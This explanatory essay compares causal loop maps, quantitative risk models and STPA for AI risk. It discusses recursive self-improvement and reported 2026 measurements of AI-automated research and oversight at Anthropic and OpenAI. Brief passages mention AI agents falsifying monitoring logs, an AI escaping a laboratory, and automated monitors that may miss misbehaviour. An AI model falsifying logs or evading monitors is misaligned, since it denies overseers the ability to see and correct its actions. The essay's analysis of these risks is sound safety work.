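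Unlike a causal loop map, a quantitative risk model lets analysts compare measures by their effects. They often divide an attack into steps and estimate each step's probability of success, sometimes in a Bayesian network. Suppose that stealing an AI model's weights takes three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, so 100 attempts a year would produce two thefts on average. Halving any one of the probabilities would prevent one of those thefts, so the company should buy the cheapest safeguard that does this.

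But attackers can respond to the safeguard. If half of them switch to another route that still works 2% of the time, the company should expect 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.5 thefts, and the safeguard has lost half its value. Analysts can add the second route to their model once they have thought of it, and a map with an arrow from "strength of the main defence" to "attacks by other routes" would prompt them to think of it. It is harder to add years of attackers and the company reacting to each other, because these networks have no loops.

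Safety engineers use another method, Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for systems in which accidents come more from poor control than from broken parts. It begins with the losses that people want to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls each process. Analysts ask how each control action could lead to harm if someone fails to take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late, and then look for the causes. If a regulator can withdraw a faulty AI system, for example, they would ask what could stop the regulator from hearing about the fault, and what could lead it to lift the ban before the developer had fixed the problem.

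*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to AI. Researchers use "loss of control" for events as different as a powerful AI suddenly escaping from a laboratory and a society slowly becoming dependent on AI. The paper tries to give these events a common structure and to help safety practitioners find the causal pathways that matter for their own systems.

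*Engineering a Safer World* reduces the method to four things every controller needs: a way to sense what is happening, an understanding of it, a way to decide, and a way to act. A company that monitors its AI agents through logs can't reliably tell what they are doing if an agent can falsify the logs. A regulator may have good information and still lack the staff to analyse it. Each of these weaknesses can be assigned to a particular controller. This is rarely possible with causal loop maps, because they include variables such as "public concern" that no single actor is responsible for.

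Analysts can find a great many weaknesses with this method, but it does not rank them. A diagram of control is also poorly suited to showing competition between companies, because rivals put pressure on one another without controlling one another. A causal loop map can show that pressure easily. The post does add loops in which AI affects the people who are supposed to oversee it. In one, as AI does more AI research, fewer employees are in a position to notice a problem and report it.

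### The loop in which AI speeds up AI research

Automated research also creates a more familiar loop: better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. A causal loop map shows this as two variables joined by two plus arrows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three situations that look the same on such a map. A feedback loop means only that the system's output becomes part of its later input, which has long been true of AI. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's mathematical sense, means that capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

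A simple equation shows how these differ. Let A be the level of AI capability, and suppose that

yearly progress = A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) is higher if better AI helps researchers a lot, and lower if each discovery is harder than the last. The outside inputs stay fixed. Starting from A = 1, capability grows as follows.

| φ | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
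| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 400 |

In the last row, capability becomes infinite after two years. Real research would reach some limit before then, and the paper discusses how a shortage of people, computing power or data could break the loop. The loop is reinforcing in every row, and the three cases are still close together after six months, so a government would need good measurements to tell them apart early.

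#### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

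凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A task counts as "led" by Claude if, roughly, Claude does most of it from general instructions while people supervise.

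This measurement adds a date and a trend that the arrow from AI capability to AI research alone lacks, and other people can criticise the method. One weakness is that Claude models judged Claude's own contribution. Another is that the 26% counts tasks above a cut-off. In August more than 90% of the work already involved at least collaboration with Claude, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks above the cut-off at once. The jump from 1% to 26% may therefore exaggerate how much Claude's contribution grew.

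The share of work that Claude leads is also different from the gain in speed. If that 26% of the work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. To reach that figure, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. They may well do so, since Claude helps with most of it, but extra staff and computing power could account for some of the difference.

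The assessment came from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have a headline figure from a well-placed evaluator but cannot check most of the evidence for it.

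OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead tracks inputs such as the use of AI agents and outputs such as the number of experiments. It also estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

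Small changes in such rates can greatly affect how often agents complete whole projects. If a project consists of four tasks of two to four hours, and success on one does not affect the others, agents would have completed the project unaided 0.3% of the time in March (0.23⁴) and 4.5% of the time in October (0.46⁴). That is a sixteenfold increase from a doubling of the success rate on single tasks. A forecaster who looked only at single tasks could miss how quickly the loop was closing.

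The loop might stay open at the tasks agents still often fail. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If every project needs some of the harder work, people remain a bottleneck however well agents do the rest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, so money and chips could become bottlenecks too.

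#### What is still unknown

Most of these figures concern the arrow from AI capability to research. The arrow from faster research back to better AI is harder to measure, because twice as many experiments may produce much less than twice the progress. Staff opinion is a poor substitute for measurement. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

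Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point to two further gaps. Nobody knows whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, or whether human oversight can keep pace. They propose tracking both, along with measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff.

According to Anthropic figures reported by 凤凰网, an automated monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by AI agents in August. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious, or one in 2,000. These figures show that oversight now depends mostly on software. No map would show this, because oversight would appear as a single minus arrow. However, the low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

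#### The decision that depends on the answer

The main policy question is whether to slow AI development, and how. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would like the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A causal loop map supports the general case for slowing development, since slowing either half of a reinforcing loop weakens the loop. But it does not help a government choose between limits on computing power and limits on how companies use AI in research.

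That choice depends on which of the three situations applies. If progress speeds up only as long as companies keep adding chips, a government could restrain it by capping the growth of their computing power. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it continues without added chips, such a cap would not stop it. The government would then have to cut companies' existing computing power or restrict their use of AI to improve AI, which would be much harder to enforce.

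Timing also depends on measurement. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A rule that takes effect at a threshold needs a better test when informed people disagree about whether a company has crossed it.

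Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The evaluators could give successive Claude models equally difficult research problems, with the same computing budget and number of staff, and compare how much progress each makes. If progress hardly changes from one model to the next, a cap on computing power would probably give the government more time. If each model makes more progress than the last, the government should prepare to regulate the use of AI in research.
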